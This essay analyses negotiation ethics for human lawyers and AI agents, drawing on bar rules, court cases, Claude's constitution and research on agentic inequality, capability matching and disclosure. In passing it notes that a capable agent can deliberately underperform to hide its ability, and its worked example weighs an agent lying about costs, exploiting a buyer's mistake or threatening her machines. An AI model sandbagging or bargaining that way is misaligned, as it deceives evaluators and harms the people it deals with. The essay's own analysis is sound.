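Todd writes that the rule allows "a degree of guile". Lawyers generally have no duty to tell the other side about relevant facts, according to an official comment quoted in course materials from the University of Texas School of Law. Under another comment, some statements don't count as material fact because of the conventions of negotiation, including estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement.

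The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must lawyers always tell the truth even when negotiating settlement agreements* (2024) discusses the ABA ethics committee's example of a statement that breaks the rule. An employer's lawyer tells a union that a benefit would cost $100 per employee, knowing that it would cost only $20. A lawyer who repeats a false figure without knowing it is false does not break the rule. According to *Office of the General Counsel*, disciplinary cases also bar lawyers from settling a case while concealing that the client has died and from misstating how much insurance is available.

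In an example from the State Bar of California, a plaintiff privately tells his lawyer that he would settle for $175,000, and the lawyer announces that his client will never take less than $375,000. According to a summary by Ezel, California's ethics committee considered this bluff about the client's reservation price permissible puffery, but considered it improper to invent an eyewitness or overstate the client's wages.

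The main justification is that experienced negotiators don't rely on such claims. Indisputably's *Negotiation Ethics and Lying about Your Bottom-Line* adds that a limit is hard to verify and is a matter of opinion, because it can change as a party learns more. The same post notes that the question changes when a lawyer negotiates for a client, because a client's instruction to accept $175,000 is a fact, even if the client may later change it. The comment also says only that such statements are "ordinarily" not material facts, and Indisputably's *Negotiation Ethics for Real World Interactions (Part II)* stresses that this leaves room for exceptions.

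Someone who has never negotiated before may not know that negotiators conventionally bluff about their limits. If a buyer believes a seller's representative who bluffs that it can't go below 110, the bluff deceives the buyer just as a lie about costs would. The justification for bluffing is therefore weakest when an expert negotiates with a novice.

The rules are also unclear about mistakes that a lawyer notices but did not cause. The State Bar of Arizona considers a lawyer whose injured client has just learned that he won't need expensive treatment after all. The lawyer must not claim that the client will need the treatment, but it is unclear whether the lawyer has to correct an opponent who plainly still thinks so.

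Courts have sometimes intervened when one side knew of the other's mistake. In *Stare v. Tate*, a California divorce case from 1971, the wife's lawyer made a $100,000 arithmetical error, which the husband's side noticed and used in its offer. The court held that she was entitled to have the agreement corrected. In *Spaulding v. Zimmerman* (1962), doctors for the defence found that a young man injured in a car crash had a life-threatening aneurysm, which his own doctors had missed. The defence lawyers settled without telling him. Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld a decision to set the settlement aside because he had been a minor and the settlement had needed a court's approval, but it did not think the lawyers had been obliged to tell him.

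### Rules for AI representatives

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic trains its models to follow, distinguishes principals, for whom Claude acts, from other people whose interests still matter. Under the document, when Claude negotiates for someone, it should be "honest and considerate" towards the other party, "without representing their interests". It should be courteous to other AI agents that are courteous in return, but it need not follow their instructions and may treat adversarial agents with suspicion.

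This is a middle position between full partisanship and impartiality. A seller's agent does not have to find the fairest price for the machine, but it must care how it treats the buyer. Elsewhere in the constitution, Askell and colleagues ask Claude basically never to lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, even with white lies. That standard is stricter than Rule 4.1 because it rules out bluffing about a reservation price. Being "considerate" presumably rules out wearing down a tired buyer, but the passage leaves unclear whether the agent must point out the buyer's mistakes.

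Honesty could prevent a principal from gaining by bluffing, but it also makes the agent's true statements more useful. Buyers who know that an agent doesn't lie can believe it when it says that early delivery is impossible below 70. But the agent would need to decline every question about its limit, even when the truth would help. If it declined only when its limit was low, buyers could infer the low limit from its refusal.

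Anthropic appears to be still working out these norms. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report from October 2026 that the company had been consulting law firms about how agents should negotiate. Two people familiar with the talks told the newspaper that Anthropic wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while respecting the need for a reasonable outcome. A person close to the company said one idea was for the user to sign a document setting out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Anthropic was also considering how often an agent should check in with its user, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". The company declined to comment.

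A signed mandate could help with a problem raised in Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*. When an agent buys its principal a snowboard he already owns, the legal questions are whether he authorised the purchase and who bears the loss. A mandate could also state how hard the agent should bargain.

An agent that considers others may do almost as well for its principal as a ruthless one. Colliander reports that Anthropic told half the agents in its book exchange to be ruthless and half to also care about whether everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus made six times as much difference. Tastes in books differ, so one person's gain need not be another's loss. Ruthless agents could have a larger advantage in a negotiation over price alone.

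Some lawyers' organisations are considering whether AI should negotiate for clients at all. Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, describes a proposed advisory opinion that AI agents should never negotiate claims, take depositions (sworn interviews before a trial), or do other work that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. The proposal also calls for clients to know when they are communicating with an AI program. An ethics committee was due to vote on the opinion in the second week of December 2026, with a final vote probably in the spring. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, include a guideline on agentic systems "authorized to act".

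Florida's proposal would keep a human lawyer responsible for each negotiation, which protects clients from incompetent agents. But the Bar regulates only lawyers, so the proposal would not stop an insurer's claims department from using AI. A claimant's lawyer who could afford to take a small case only by delegating the negotiation to AI might have to turn it down, and the claimant would then face the insurer's agent alone.

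### A sale with a far abler representative

Suppose the machine seller uses a leading AI model, and the buyer is a workshop owner who negotiates for herself in the evenings. The price and the delivery date are still to be agreed. As before, early delivery costs the seller 70 and is worth 130 to the buyer. The table shows the outcomes that different negotiating methods might produce.

| What the seller's agent does | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
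|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes early delivery and accepts an equal split | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Stays silent about its limit and presses for a high price | 125 | 55 | 5 |
| Bluffs or lies to get 40 more than the standard price of 80 | 120 | 50 | 10 |
| Takes advantage of the buyer's mistake about the value | 150 | 80 | −20 |
| Threatens to shut down her older machines | 138 | 68 | −8 |

Finding early delivery is the easiest step to defend. The agent asks about the workshop's schedule, learns that the production line is idle, and suggests a date that adds 20 to the surplus. But it must not let the buyer think it is advising her. Another ABA rule forbids a lawyer to imply that he is neutral when dealing with someone who has no lawyer, and requires him to try to correct any misunderstanding about his role. Such a misunderstanding is more likely with AI, because the buyer may use the same model at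 home as her own adviser.

The agent also need not tell the buyer that the seller would accept 70. She can still judge whether the machine is worth the price to her.

Asking for 125 is lawful too, although on Valdman's account of exploitation it could be wrong if the buyer can't reasonably refuse. The agent should not cut the price on its own authority. It can tell the seller that 125 is achievable, but a customer who later finds out what others paid may not come back. The seller can then cap the price at 115, which would leave the buyer with 15.

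Suppose the agent tells the buyer, "We won't deliver early for less than 40 extra." If the seller would accept less, this is a bluff, which Rule 4.1 would usually tolerate from a lawyer. If the agent instead says, "Early delivery costs us 40 extra," when the real cost is 10, it is making a false statement of fact, much like the employer's claim about the $100 benefit. Either statement might lead to a price of 120. A Claude agent that followed its constitution could make neither, but it could say, "Our offer is 120." The buyer does worse paying 125 under honest pressure than paying 120 after a lie, so rules against deception do not guarantee her a good share.

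Suppose next that the buyer has counted a week's output twice and believes the machine is worth 160 to her. The agent sees the error and could sell at 150, leaving her 20 worse off than with no deal. A lawyer who had not caused the mistake might be allowed to stay silent, although a court might later correct the contract. But staying silent here does more harm than staying silent about the seller's limit, because it lets her agree to a loss.

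An AI agent that checks every figure will also notice far more mistakes than a human negotiator would, so permission to exploit them is worth more to the seller and costs buyers more. A reasonable rule would require the agent to correct a buyer's mistake if it knows the buyer would refuse the deal once aware of it. The seller would lose only profits it could not have made from an informed buyer, and it could still ask for 125.

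The agent may warn the buyer that it will sell the machine to someone else, but it may not threaten to shut down the machines she already owns. This holds even if the seller tells it to make the threat, because being loyal to the seller does not include helping the seller commit extortion.

### Agents for those who have none

An honest agent can still take 55 of the 60, so rules of conduct leave much of the inequality in place. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) examine the disparities in power and outcomes that arise from unequal access to AI agents and from differences in the agents' quality or number. They warn that such differences could directly worsen the weaker party's results in a negotiation. They also doubt that existing law can deal with disadvantages that build up gradually. A buyer who overpays by 2 on each of 500 purchases loses 1,000, but no single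 overpayment is large enough to justify a lawsuit.

One remedy is to give everyone an adequate agent. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", under which access to agents would be what Rawls called a primary good, something people need whatever their aims. A government could run a public agent or subsidise private ones. Relying on a single provider, however, might weaken competition and make people dependent on that provider.

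An agent also needs permission to use the platforms where people trade. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that lawyers and brokers now give mainly to the wealthy. But platforms can block agents through technical barriers and terms of service, and Amazon has won a preliminary injunction against the AI company Perplexity. Pattison and colleagues propose that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an authorised agent.

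A basic agent would probably protect the workshop owner better against a loss than against a small share of the surplus. It could find the error in her figures and refuse to pay 150. But in Bergemann and colleagues' experiment, even capable models got only about 22% of the potential surplus when they bought from o3. For the workshop owner, that would be about 13 of the 60. A reliable agent may be cheaper than a skilled bargainer, since the most faithful model in *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* was Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a fairly small model that anyone can download.

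### Matching agents by capability

A marketplace could instead require both sides to use agents of similar ability. If it weakened the seller's agent, the two sides might overlook the option of early delivery and gain only 20 each, whereas they could gain 30 each if it gave the buyer an equally strong agent. Sharp and colleagues similarly warn that caps on agents' power could hold back innovation.

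Matching also requires a reliable test. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) notes that a capable agent can hide its ability by deliberately underperforming, but a weak agent may not be able to fake an ability it lacks. A test can therefore certify that an agent meets a minimum standard, but it can't reliably keep strong agents out of a class meant for weak ones. The minimum standard may be worth having by itself. Colliander writes that Anthropic's researchers compared agents with American stockbrokers, who must pass licensing exams and seek the best available price. The researchers suggested that agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client.

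### Verified limits on the seller

A seller might promise to leave buyers a certain share of the value and prove that its agent keeps the promise. Xie distinguishes two kinds of proof. Execution evidence shows that the agent followed the promised pricing rule, which can protect a buyer from overcharging. Signal evidence shows what information the agent had about the product's value to the buyer, which may instead persuade her to pay more.

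Suppose the seller's agent correctly estimates that the machine is worth 130, and the seller promises to leave the buyer 20% of that value. The seller can then charge up to 104. The buyer thinks the machine is worth only 110 and insists on the same 20%, so she will pay at most 88. The seller would accept 88, since its cost is 70. If the seller can prove that its estimate rests on good data, the buyer raises her own estimate to 130 and pays 104. The sale would have happened at 88 anyway, so the proof only transfers 16 from her to the seller. If the seller had been unwilling to go below 104, however, the sale would have depended on the proof.

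Because the seller chooses what to prove, it considers only its own profit. Xie shows that the seller may provide too little verification when buyers would get much of the benefit, for example by no longer having to investigate offers themselves, and too much when verification mainly helps it charge more.

Proof of restraint can also benefit the seller. In one of Xie's numerical examples, the buyer relaxes its demand from 25% of the estimated value to 5% once the seller can prove that it follows a restrained rule, and the seller's payoff rises by 29% before the cost of the proof. Xie chose the numbers to show that this can happen, so they aren't evidence of how common it would be. Such a proof also can't establish that the promised share is fair.

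### Disclosure

The easiest remedy is to tell people what they are dealing with. Pattison and colleagues think agents should identify their purpose and the person who authorised them. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* project plans an open, neutral service that would rate agents on their performance and on legal duties such as care and loyalty. People could use the ratings to judge how capable their agent is, which they may not learn from experience, since participants in Project Deal did not seem to notice when a weaker agent represented them.

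A persistent identity makes disclosure more useful. In Xie's model, an excessive offer can damage a seller's relationship with a buyer even if the buyer refuses it, provided the buyer's agent can trace the offer to that seller. A seller that can start again under a new name has less reason to avoid making such offers.

Disclosure helps most when people can act on it. A workshop owner who learns that she is facing a top-rated agent might get a better agent of her own or approach another supplier. If she can do neither, she may still have to pay 125, even though she knows why that is the price.
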